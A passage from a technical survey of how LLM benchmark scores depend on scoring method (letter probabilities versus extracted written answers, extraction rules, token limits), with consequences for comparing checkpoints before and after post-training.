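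The sharpening also affects first tokens that carry content. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines factual questions on which a model gave the correct answer's opening tokens a probability of at least 0.2 but started with a wrong token. In base models, the wrong token's probability was around 0.3 at every size from about one billion to about 70 billion parameters, while in instruction-tuned models it rose with size. A higher first-token probability after post-training is therefore poor evidence of better knowledge.

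### How much probability the options hold

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the options' share directly. Its "option mass" is the total probability of the options' first tokens at the scored position, which for letter scoring is the m defined above. Evaluation software often hides option mass by renormalising, which means dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options. The results add up to 100% whether the options started with nearly all the probability or nearly none.

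Their main case is a forecasting task. The prompt quotes a reading-comprehension question with its four lettered options and its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. Models tended to answer the quoted question first. On Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the five numbers had a median option mass of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the most probable token was nearly always an answer letter. The software still returned a forecast for every question. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those it got wrong. Their AUC was 0.49. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.)

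Guo and colleagues then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scored the next token. The median option mass rose above 0.5 on all nine models they tested this way, and the average AUC for the three Qwen3 models rose modestly to 0.62. The forecasts still had a slightly higher squared error than a constant guess of 50%.

Starting the reply in this way is called prefilling. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) had already proposed it for letter scoring, along with a check on whether the model's most probable token is one of the options. In the formula, prefilling replaces the sum over openers with one fixed opener, such as "The correct answer is". Prefilling doesn't always work. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, measured the probability that a model replies with a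 valid bare number. With 30 numbers to choose from, this probability was between 0.211 and nearly 1 for most instruction-tuned models. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it stayed below 0.0001 for every range of numbers, even with a prefilled opening.

A high option mass can also be misleading. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, adding a space before each option raised the mass on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. The mass rose only because all five options now began with the same token, the space, which also made their first-token scores identical.

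The same paper has evidence that the relative probabilities of the options can indicate whether an answer is right even when the option mass is low. The software library lm-polygraph prompts a model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence score. On the three Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on MMLU questions. The raw probability of "True" didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUC to 0.66, and to 0.86 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Low option mass is therefore a reason to check a letter score against written answers, but it can't by itself show that the score is wrong.

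### Mismatches in the chat models of 2023 and 2024

*A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) found that 17 models, 65% of those it tested, chose mostly or only "A" under letter scoring. Some models wrote an explanation or a phrase such as "The answer is" before giving their choice. The Mistral-based models, which began with the letter, gave similar results under letter scoring and in their written answers.

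In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the highest-scoring option with the written answer, question by question, for six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply, and averaged the results over ten shuffles of the options. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the option whose letter scored highest for Llama-2-7B-Chat differed from its written answer in up to 66.2% of cases. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate was 13.3%. The smaller model declined to answer about half of these questions, which explains a large part of its mismatch, but a considerable part was unrelated to refusal.

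The prompts came in four versions. The loosest told the model to select one option, and stricter ones asked it to give only a single letter or to start with one. The stricter wording reduced the mismatch for most models but didn't eliminate it. The fourth version showed a sample format that ended in "Answer: C", which increased the mismatch for five of the six models. With that prompt, "C" was the highest-scoring letter for Llama-2-70B-Chat about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

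An overlapping team followed up with *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which adds Google's Gemma-7B. Both papers tested MMLU without solved examples, using a prompt that asked for a single letter. The Gemma row below comes from the second paper and the others from the first:

| Chat model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy by letter scoring | Accuracy of written answers |
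|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Letter scoring underrated every model here, most of all the models with the most mismatches. The last column also shows that two methods can have similar accuracy but often choose different answers. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the two accuracies are only 0.4 points apart, but the methods chose different answers to one question in ten. Most of those differences must have cancelled out or been between two wrong answers.

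The mismatch came partly from how the models began their responses. In the second paper, Wang and colleagues report that Llama 2 models always started with a space token and that Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" before its letter. They tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, which made the letter-scored answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones. When they shuffled the options, Gemma's written answers varied much less than its letter-scored ones, while for Mistral-7B the two varied equally. So for the models with high mismatch, the written answer was a more reliable sign of what the model would choose, as well as more accurate.

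Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, used a different prompt for letter scoring. It ended with "The correct answer is", which resembles a prefilled opener but was part of the prompt. On MMLU, the letter-scored and written answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat differed on 18.6% of questions, compared with 51.4% in the table above. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, the figures were 23.8% and 35.3%. These results are consistent with the added words having the same effect as a prefilled opener, but the two teams' methods also differed in other ways, and other models don't fit the pattern. Llama-2-70B-Chat had a slightly higher mismatch rate than in the table, and Mistral-7B-Instruct had a rate of 60.8%, several times that of either Mistral-7B version in the table. A prompt that works for one chat model can fail for another, and a model whose letter-scored and written answers usually match under one prompt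 may not do so under a different one.

### One checkpoint under several scoring paths

All the models in those studies are now old, and newer ones follow instructions much better. Better instruction-following has not removed the problem. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored a single checkpoint of Qwen3-14B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions along four scoring paths:

| Prompt | Solved examples | How the answer was obtained | Accuracy |
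|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | None | Extracted from a written reply | 77.2% |
| Chat template | Five | Extracted from a written reply | 75.2% |
| Plain text | Five | Likelihood of the options | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Not stated | Letter scoring at the first position | 21.1% |

The first three results are within two points (20 questions) of one another. The fourth is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the selected letter can have had little to do with the question. Verma attributes this result to the template being incompatible with the scored position. The software scored letters at the start of the model's turn, but this model did not reliably put one there. Qwen3 models can also begin a turn with a section of reasoning, which may have contributed, but Verma did not isolate the cause.

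The same comparison between letter scoring with a chat template and written answers gave a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. The Llama result is in some ways more worrying than the Qwen one. An evaluator who sees Qwen's 21.1% will suspect the software, but could easily mistake a 12.6-point drop for a real loss of knowledge if the base model is scored with plain text and its post-trained version with a chat template.

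Verma also tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five solved examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This shows that the order of the examples can change the score, but five orders on one model can't establish how large the effect usually is.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On two of the benchmarks, they could compare likelihood scoring with written answers for the eight models with public weights. The larger, RedSage-Bench, has 30,000 questions in five subject areas. The last column below is the average over those areas after the team standardised the prompts, length limits and other settings and used another language model to identify the answer in each written response.

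| Model | Likelihood | Written answer | Written answer, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |
| Primus-Nemotron-70B | 84.1% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Primus-Merged-8B | 73.8% | 79.0% | 75.1% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 74.4% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 85.3% | 84.8% |

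For five of the eight models, the first two columns differ by 0.3 to 4 points, and for a sixth by 5.2. The other two, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6, have large gaps in opposite directions. Standardising the procedure raised Gemma-4's written score to the level of its likelihood score, so the original written score was misleading. For Qwen3.6, the likelihood score was misleading. The audit mentions that Qwen3.6 writes reasoning before its answer, which fits the opener explanation, but Berriche and colleagues did not test this.

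The two original scores for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, differ by only 1.2 points, and both are close to what guessing would give. After standardisation, the model scored 84.7%. An evaluator who took agreement between the two methods as proof of accuracy would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about cybersecurity. Such agreement is reassuring only if at least one of the methods is known to work for that model.

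The second benchmark, the computer security part of MMLU, has only 100 questions, so its scores are much less precise. The gap between likelihood and written scores again varied between models. Qwen3.6 scored 80% by likelihood and 57% with written answers, while two models scored the same both ways. Gemma-4 scored 66% by likelihood and 59% with written answers, but 90% after standardisation.

The audit also shows how written scores go wrong. RedSage-Bench's original software stopped the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before reaching an answer, so its replies were empty and it scored 0%. (The table uses its score without this stopping rule.) Another model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% when the software required an exact match and 80.0% on the same replies when the software accepted any that began with the right letter. The prompt for another benchmark,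 CyberMetric, specified the reply format "ANSWER: X". Gemma-4 copied the X instead of replacing it with the letter of its answer, and scored 4.0%. A third benchmark, SecEval, set a limit of five tokens per reply, which was below the minimum limit that GPT-5.4's service accepted. Every request failed, and the software searched the error messages for answer letters, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

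A mismatch therefore shows that at least one of the two scores misrepresents the model's answers, but not which one. Berriche and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. However, a claim about performance in use depends on the written answer, and evaluators can more easily find errors in reading it because they can look at the replies.

### Base models without a chat style

The two methods can also disagree for reasons other than chat openers. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared base models on MMLU by likelihood and by written answers with step-by-step reasoning. OLMo-2-7B was 0.2 points ahead of Qwen-2.5-3B when scored by likelihood, but 2.9 points behind when scored on written answers. The 0.2-point lead was practically a tie, so the 3.1-point change in the gap matters more than the reversed ranking.

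Qin and colleagues argue that likelihood scoring is closer to a test of whether knowledge is accessible, since the model only has to give the correct option more probability than the others, whereas to write an answer it also has to organise the knowledge and put it into words. They suggest that models trained on more question-and-answer text get more practice at this, so their scores rise more when they write their answers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the written test also let the models reason, which could account for some of the difference in scores.

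If they are right, the same difference should appear between checkpoints of one model. Post-training consists largely of practice in answering questions, so it should raise written scores more than likelihood scores. But when Sick and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E2B further, its likelihood score rose much more than its written score. That model had already been through post-training, so it probably had less to learn about writing answers. Which score rises more seems to depend on what the starting checkpoint already does well.

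### Consequences for comparisons before and after post-training

A mismatch at one checkpoint doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison between two. Let the offset be the letter score minus the written score at a given checkpoint. Then:

change in letter score = change in written score + change in offset

If letter scoring underrates a model by six points both before and after training, the errors cancel and the measured change is correct. A claim that the model kept its capability can be wrong if training changes the size of the error, which is likely when a base model becomes a chat model.

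Lyu and colleagues tested four base models and their chat versions on three benchmarks, so the change from base to chat can be calculated under each method. Besides letter scoring, they used the hybrid format, which scores the full text of each listed option. The table gives the change in points for MMLU and for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Model | Written answer | Letter scoring | Full option text |
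|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | −5.6 | −2.3 | −6.2 |
| MMLU | Llama-2-7B | +7.4 | +9.5 | +4.7 |
| MMLU | Llama-2-13B | +5.3 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| MMLU | Llama-2-70B | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B | −8.7 | −5.1 | −3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B | +39.2 | +12.6 | −0.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-13B | −3.5 | −2.9 | +0.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-2-70B | −1.4 | −16.4 | +4.4 |

Letter scoring does better here than one would expect from the mismatch rates. It gives the right direction of change in all eight rows and in the four comparisons on Belebele, the third benchmark, which tests reading. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the change it measures is within four points of the change measured from written answers. The median discrepancy is about 2.6 points.

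Likelihood scores track written answers well enough to detect a large loss, but not to support a claim that nothing changed by more than a point or two. Llama-2-13B gained 5.3 points on MMLU with written answers but only 0.9 when Lyu and colleagues scored the full option text, a result that many model reports would describe as unchanged. On TruthfulQA, the full-text score of Llama-2-7B barely moved while the accuracy of its written answers rose from 21.3% to 60.5%. Some of that rise probably occurred because the base model didn't give usable answers, so it should not all count as new knowledge. Even so, the stable likelihood score was badly wrong as evidence about performance in use. On Llama-2-70B, letter scoring exaggerated a loss, showing a drop of 16.4 points when the accuracy of written answers fell by only 1.4.

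The mismatch rate puts a limit on errors of this kind. Two methods that choose the same option are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of questions on which they choose differently. For a change between checkpoints, the limits add up:

|change in letter score − change in written score| ≤ mismatch before + mismatch after

For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the highest-scoring option differed from the written answer on 23.6% of questions before post-training and 15.5% after. The changes in letter score and written-answer accuracy could therefore in principle have differed by 39 points, though they differed by only one. The limit is far too loose to be useful at such mismatch rates, but if the mismatch were 0.5% at both checkpoints, the two changes could differ by at most one point.

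Rates that low do seem possible with a suitable prompt. Guo and colleagues used letter scoring to get reading-comprehension answers from three Qwen3 models on 240 passages, with a prompt that told the model to answer with exactly one of the four letters. The highest-scoring letter matched the written answer in every case where they could extract one. Together with Verma's three compatible paths and the small gaps for most models in the cybersecurity audit, this is strong evidence against rejecting letter scoring altogether. When a model does start with a letter, the scored position contains its answer, and letter scoring gives nearly the same results as generating the answer while taking less computation. But the exceptions in the audit include recent and capable models that an evaluator could not have identified beforehand by name or size, so the match has to be checked on each checkpoint.

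The check matters less when both checkpoints are chat models with similar habits. For example, Kim and No trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with reinforcement learning and tested whether it kept its general abilities. Its accuracy went from 32.71% to 32.92% on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark, and from 59.89% to 60.81% on IFEval, which tests whether generated replies follow instructions. The model already had a chat style, so a large change in offset is less likely than in a comparison with a base model. It is still possible, because the same kind of training made the top opener more probable. Kim and No point out that IFEval is the most sensitive of their tests to how a reply begins, but it doesn't cover the knowledge tested by MMLU-Pro. Having both checkpoints write answers to a few hundred MMLU-Pro questions would have tested the match directly.

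## How answer format affects scores on generated text

A model's highest-ranked letter may differ from the answer it would write. Scoring the answers that both checkpoints write resolves this problem with premise 3. Premise 1, that the score means the same thing before and after post-training, is still in doubt because post-training changes where and how a model states its answer, while the extraction rule stays the same.

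*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) includes an example from the ARC science questions. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ends its reply with a plain sentence giving B as the answer. After reinforcement learning, the model ends with `\boxed{B}`, a typesetting command that many math benchmarks use to mark the final answer. Both replies are correct, but software that reads only boxed answers gives the first no credit.

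### A 35-point gain on MATH

Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, measured how much of a real gain coincided with this kind of change. They compared two checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. The first had undergone supervised fine-tuning, and the second had also undergone reinforcement learning on math, structured output, tool use and multiple-choice questions. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the average of seven subject scores rose from 48.7% to 84.8%. Pooled over all 5,000 problems, the gain was 34.8 points.

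| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a boxed answer | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Correct among boxed answers | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Credited among replies without a box | 1.5% | 11.4% |

Let e be the share of replies with a box, a the accuracy among them, and u the share of the other replies that get credit. Then:

score = e × a + (1 − e) × u

With 0 for the earlier checkpoint and 1 for the later one, the gain splits into three parts:

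gain = (e₁ − e₀) × a₀ + e₁ × (a₁ − a₀) + [(1 − e₁) × u₁ − (1 − e₀) × u₀]

Boxing more answers at the old accuracy accounts for 0.364 × 0.911, or 33.2 points, of the gain. More accurate boxed answers add 0.916 × 0.015, or 1.4 points, and the change in credit for unboxed replies adds 0.3. Using unrounded figures, Raj and colleagues attribute 33.13 points, or 95.2% of the gain, to boxing more answers.

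The split depends slightly on the weights. The formula does not subtract the credit that a newly boxed reply might have earned without the box. If, to correct for this, the first part is multiplied by a₀ − u₀ instead of a₀ and the last part becomes (1 − e₁) × (u₁ − u₀), boxing accounts for 94% of the gain.

The decomposition can't show that the model learned almost no mathematics. Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed replies, so it is unknown how many contained a correct answer. The problems with boxed answers may also differ between the two checkpoints. If the earlier checkpoint tended to omit the box when it couldn't solve a problem, then the later one, which boxed 36 percentage points more of its replies at the same accuracy, would have solved many problems that the earlier one could not.

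The unread replies do set limits on the real gain. Assume that every credited answer was correct, and let f be the share of all replies that earned nothing because they had no box. Each checkpoint's true accuracy then lies between its score and its score plus f, so:

measured gain − f₀ ≤ true gain ≤ measured gain + f₁

Here f₀ is 44.1 points and f₁ is 7.4, so the true change could range from a 9-point loss to a 42-point gain. If half of the earlier checkpoint's uncredited replies were right and all of the later checkpoint's were wrong, the model improved by about 13 points.

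Other results from the same two checkpoints suggest that the true gain was well below 35 points. The earlier checkpoint already solved 72.9% of the problems in AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, and the later one solved 74.4%. Most MATH problems are easier, so a model that solves nearly three-quarters of AIME is unlikely to fail half of MATH. Many of the earlier checkpoint's unboxed answers were therefore probably correct. This evidence is circumstantial, and regrading the replies would be a much better test.

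In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers*, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from zero to 83.5% under the original scoring, which mostly looked for a final "ANSWER:" line. When a language model judged every reply instead, the base model scored 85.0% and the fine-tuned one 92.0%, a gain of only 7 points. The base model's replies were generated afresh for the second comparison, with a higher length limit, so the two gains don't come from identical text. The comparison is cleaner for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the judge read its saved replies. Regrading raised its score by 17 points on the plain tasks and by 18.5 on those that came with written procedures.

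### Losses that are real and losses that are not

Raj and colleagues' model also got much worse at one task. XQuAD asks questions about a passage supplied in the prompt, and the expected answer is a short stretch of that passage. The score is F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. On the Indian-language questions, F1 fell 19.3 points, from 36.5 to 17.2. Over the same training, F1 on the English version rose 11.7 points, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose 10.6 points, and accuracy on the Indian-language version of MMLU-Pro rose 21.8 points.

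The reason seems to be that the model had begun answering in English. The share of English answers to these questions rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. An English answer shares few words with a reference answer in Hindi or Tamil, even if the model understood the passage well. The multiple-choice tests could not detect the change, because their answers are option letters.

Long answers can also lower F1. A fifteen-word answer that contains a three-word reference has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. Extra length probably didn't lower F1 here, because the later checkpoint's answers had a median length of 14 characters and a regrade that tolerated surrounding prose changed F1 by at most 0.24 points. Raj and colleagues don't report a length for the earlier checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the answers became shorter or longer.

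Length mattered more in a later round of training, in which another language model judged the replies, and whether the model appeared to improve depended on the metric. One checkpoint from that round, with a median answer length of 83 characters, scored 5.6 points higher on F1 than before the round but 4.2 points lower on exact match, even though the matching rule had become more lenient by then.

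Whether the drop on XQuAD is a loss of capability depends on which capability is meant. Performance has clearly got worse for someone who asks in Tamil and gets an answer in English, but the model may still be able to find the answer in the passage. Translating the English answers and grading them again would help show whether it can.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports two losses in accuracy from the same experiment, one real and one caused by the scoring. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies about company filings, repeated the training eight times, and tested each model on three tasks of 160 questions. One task was to extract a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date. Partway through training, accuracy on this task averaged 61.6% under strict matching, compared with 97.5% at the start under a more tolerant rule. Most of the apparent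 errors were harmless differences such as "1" for "Item 1". Treating these as equal raised accuracy to 98.8%.

The real loss was on a task that asked the model to assign each query to one of five categories, where accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. At the end of training, 25.8% of replies gave the wrong category and 10.6% gave none of the five. Some of these invalid replies were invented categories in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", which even a lenient scorer could not mark correct. Accuracy had been lower still midway through training, at 58.7%, and partly recovered because the model gave fewer invalid categories. The share of wrong but valid categories kept rising, so the recovery in total accuracy did not show that the model was getting better at the task.

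### Same text, different rules

These studies compare different checkpoints, so the model and its format change together. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma removed the model from the comparison by saving one set of replies and scoring them in three ways. The replies came from Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school math problems:

| Extraction rule | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
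| Take the last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.4% |
| Take the number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| Look for a phrase such as "answer is" or a final equals sign, then fall back on the last number | 720 | 54.6% |

The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working, although it looks the most flexible. The first rule found some answers that the second missed because the model had kept writing after the marker. The first rule isn't necessarily the best in general, since the last number in a reply can also be an incidental figure that happens to match the key. Verma did not compare the three rules with an answer-equivalence checker, so the experiment shows how much the choice of rule can change a score but not which score is right.

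People can check whether pattern matching misses correct answers by reading a sample. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares pattern matching, a language-model judge and human graders. For Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, pattern matching gave 57.0%, the judge 92.3% and the human graders 92.0%, so pattern matching missed more than a third of the correct answers. For Gemma-3-27B on MMLU, all three gave 80.0%, so the error from pattern matching can differ greatly between models and benchmarks.

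A rule for extracting answers distorts a comparison most when it suits one checkpoint's style better than the other's. The scoring software in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* originally took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer. Some replies stated the answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, so the software took an option from the explanation instead. On one test, the paper traced a 29.8-point advantage for the fine-tuned model to this rule, which penalised long replies but not short ones.

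Lenient answer extraction can also bias scores. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, asked models to put their answers in a box, but their public leaderboard searched the rest of the reply whenever the box was missing, so models that ignored the instruction were scored more leniently than models that followed it. One model that boxed 6% of its exam answers ranked two places above another that boxed 95%. When the team switched to accepting only boxed answers, 49 of the 215 published scores moved by more than ten points.

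The strict score doesn't measure knowledge either, because it counts only boxed answers. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model tuned for Taiwan, boxed 32.2% of its exam answers. It scored 16.5% under the strict rule and 47.9% under the lenient rule, which also accepts answers outside the box. The leaderboard now shows both scores for each model, which is sensible as long as nobody compares one model's strict score with another's lenient score.

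### Length limits

Evaluators also have to decide how much a model may write. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the GSM8K problems under a series of limits, without changing the weights, the prompts or the extraction rule:

| Maximum tokens | Accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

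With a limit below 512 tokens, the score depends mainly on whether the model reaches its answer before the limit. Above 1,024, raising the limit made no difference. In a second run of the experiment, raising it to 4,096 changed seven of the 1,319 answers and corrected none of the wrong ones.

When the token limit didn't cut them off, the replies averaged about 290 tokens. If post-training made them a third shorter without affecting the reasoning, the score at a 256-token limit could rise by tens of points. Training that made them longer could lower the score just as misleadingly. Post-training often changes reply length, so a limit that is long enough for one checkpoint may cut off replies from the other.

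Models that reason before answering need the highest token limits. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode used every token on reasoning, and its accuracy was 8.4%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem that made a trained checkpoint look broken. The checkpoint's reasoning filled a 512-token limit, and the software then took an intermediate number as the answer. Verma raised the limit to 2,048, turned reasoning off, accepted only boxed answers and ran the base model through the same script. The trained checkpoint scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%, a difference of two questions out of 200.

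A longer token limit doesn't always help. Huang and colleagues doubled a reasoning model's limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens on a set of Taiwanese questions about accounting and auditing law. The model gave readable answers to 130 questions where it had previously failed to, but no longer gave them to 103 others, and accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Most of the replies that hit the limit were still alternating between interpretations of the law. In such cases, the missing answer is partly the model's own failure, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a truncated reply would have been correct.

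### How common the problem is

Answer extraction is still unreliable with newer models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested frontier models on problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad. Minor formatting fixes to the answers, such as removing item labels, raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. The fixes made no difference to the scores of models whose answers were already clean.

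The share of unread answers can also vary widely within a model family. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed on 94.1% of EuroLLM-1.7B's MMLU replies, 1.2% of the 9-billion-parameter version's, and 0.1% of Gemma-3-27B's. If two checkpoints' failure rates differed as much as those of the two EuroLLM models, the limits worked out for MATH would make comparing their scores almost meaningless. With failure rates of 0.1% at both checkpoints, the uncertainty would be only 0.1 points in either direction.

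Solved examples in the prompt don't reliably prevent parsing failures, though evaluators often use them to get base models to follow a format. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), one parser failed on 19.5% of replies when the prompt had no examples and on 76% when it had five. For Llama 3.3 70B, the parsing error was about twice as large as the real loss of accuracy from adding the examples.

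### What saved replies can reveal

Many of these errors leave evidence in the text. Huang and colleagues' first prompt illustrated the answer format with 甲, the first character in a traditional Chinese series used much like A, B, C and D. Mistral-Large-675B copied the example and used that series for all its answers, so it scored 58.2% and came last. The team converted the characters in its saved replies to letters and predicted a score of 83.4%. A new run with a corrected prompt gave 83.9%, which put the model first. The faulty prompt had spoiled only 17 of 60,389 replies from another model, Qwen3.8-27B.

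Other errors need a new run, and some affect likelihood scoring as well:

| Source of error | Also affects likelihood scoring? | What saved replies can show |
|---|---|---|
| The extraction rule misses or misreads an answer | No | The error and, after regrading, the corrected score |
| The reply hits the length limit | No | How often it happens, but not what the answer would have been |
| The answer is in the wrong language | Not with option letters | The change of language and, after translation, whether the answer is right |
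| The prompt or template suits one checkpoint better | Yes | Symptoms such as copied examples, but seldom the full effect |
| The order of options or solved examples favors some answers | Yes | Little without runs in other orders |
| One checkpoint does better with reasoning on, the other with it off | Yes, if reasoning would change the answer | Only the mode that the evaluator used |

Extraction and truncation problems therefore occur only in generative scoring, but evaluators can find both by reading replies and counting those that hit the length limit. They can also separate the effect of the extraction rule from other effects by applying one rule to both old and new replies, as Berriche and colleagues did in their cybersecurity audit.

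Whether training appears to improve a model can depend on its reasoning mode, even when the software extracts every answer correctly. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning and tested it on AIME 2024. With reasoning off, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, which is five more problems out of 30. With reasoning on, it fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, averaged over several runs, a drop that regrading the reasoning-off replies could not have revealed.

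Replies also don't show which checkpoint produced them. Raj and colleagues first compared their trained model with the wrong supervised checkpoint, whose scores matched those of the right one on nearly every benchmark. MMLU changed by −0.8 points in this comparison, which many reports would have described as no change. They found the mistake in the recorded path to the model's files, and with the right checkpoint the change was +9.5 points.

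## Choosing among listed options and knowing the answer

Even when software extracts every answer correctly, a multiple-choice score can misrepresent a model's knowledge, because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few wrong ones. This casts doubt on premise 2 of the retention argument, that the highest-ranked option reflects the capability in question.

A model that has learned how to keep soup hot can write "a thermos" without seeing any options. A model that can't produce an answer may still identify "a vacuum flask" as the best of four options, perhaps by ruling out the bowl and the paper bag. Under letter scoring, the model must also match that option to its label, B.

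*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this connection symbol binding and measures it by asking a model the same question with its options in every possible order, which takes 24 prompts for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent option, whether or not that option is correct. A model that always answers "A" picks each option in 6 of the 24 orders and scores 25%, while a model that picks the same option regardless of its letter scores 100%.

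*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" A model that gets these wrong probably has trouble with the multiple-choice format, since it only has to find "yellow" in the list and give its letter.

Some evidence suggests that models choose an option before they link it to a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. When they reassigned the letters and left the options in place, probes at that point could still predict the position of the chosen option but not its new letter. Probes could predict the letter only around the word "Answer:". Both models were already post-trained,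 so the experiment doesn't show how post-training changes either step.

A model can also recognize the right answer in a list without being able to recall it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If every format drew on the same stored fact, a model that could retrieve the fact in one format should be able to retrieve it in another as soon as it could handle that format. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, it could not. When the model could produce a fact in its own words, it could usually retrieve it in the other formats too, but success in formats such as multiple choice was a less reliable sign that it could produce the fact itself.

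The share of failures depends on the threshold for counting a fact as retrieved. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 50.3% at the main threshold and 33.5% at a stricter one, which also left fewer cases to test. A separate experiment on other models suggests the same conclusion. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off a small set of components tied to one fact in one format lowered accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats changed by at most 8%.

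### Practice with the format

Post-training on questions and answers can teach a model to compare listed options and reply with a letter. Some developers train for this deliberately. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included MMLU's training questions and synthetic examples meant to help the model use what it already knew to answer multiple-choice questions.

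A simple formula shows what this can do to a score. Let r be the share of questions on which the model recognises the right option, and b the share of those on which it binds the option to the right letter. If it otherwise guesses among four letters:

letter score = r × b + (1 − r × b) / 4

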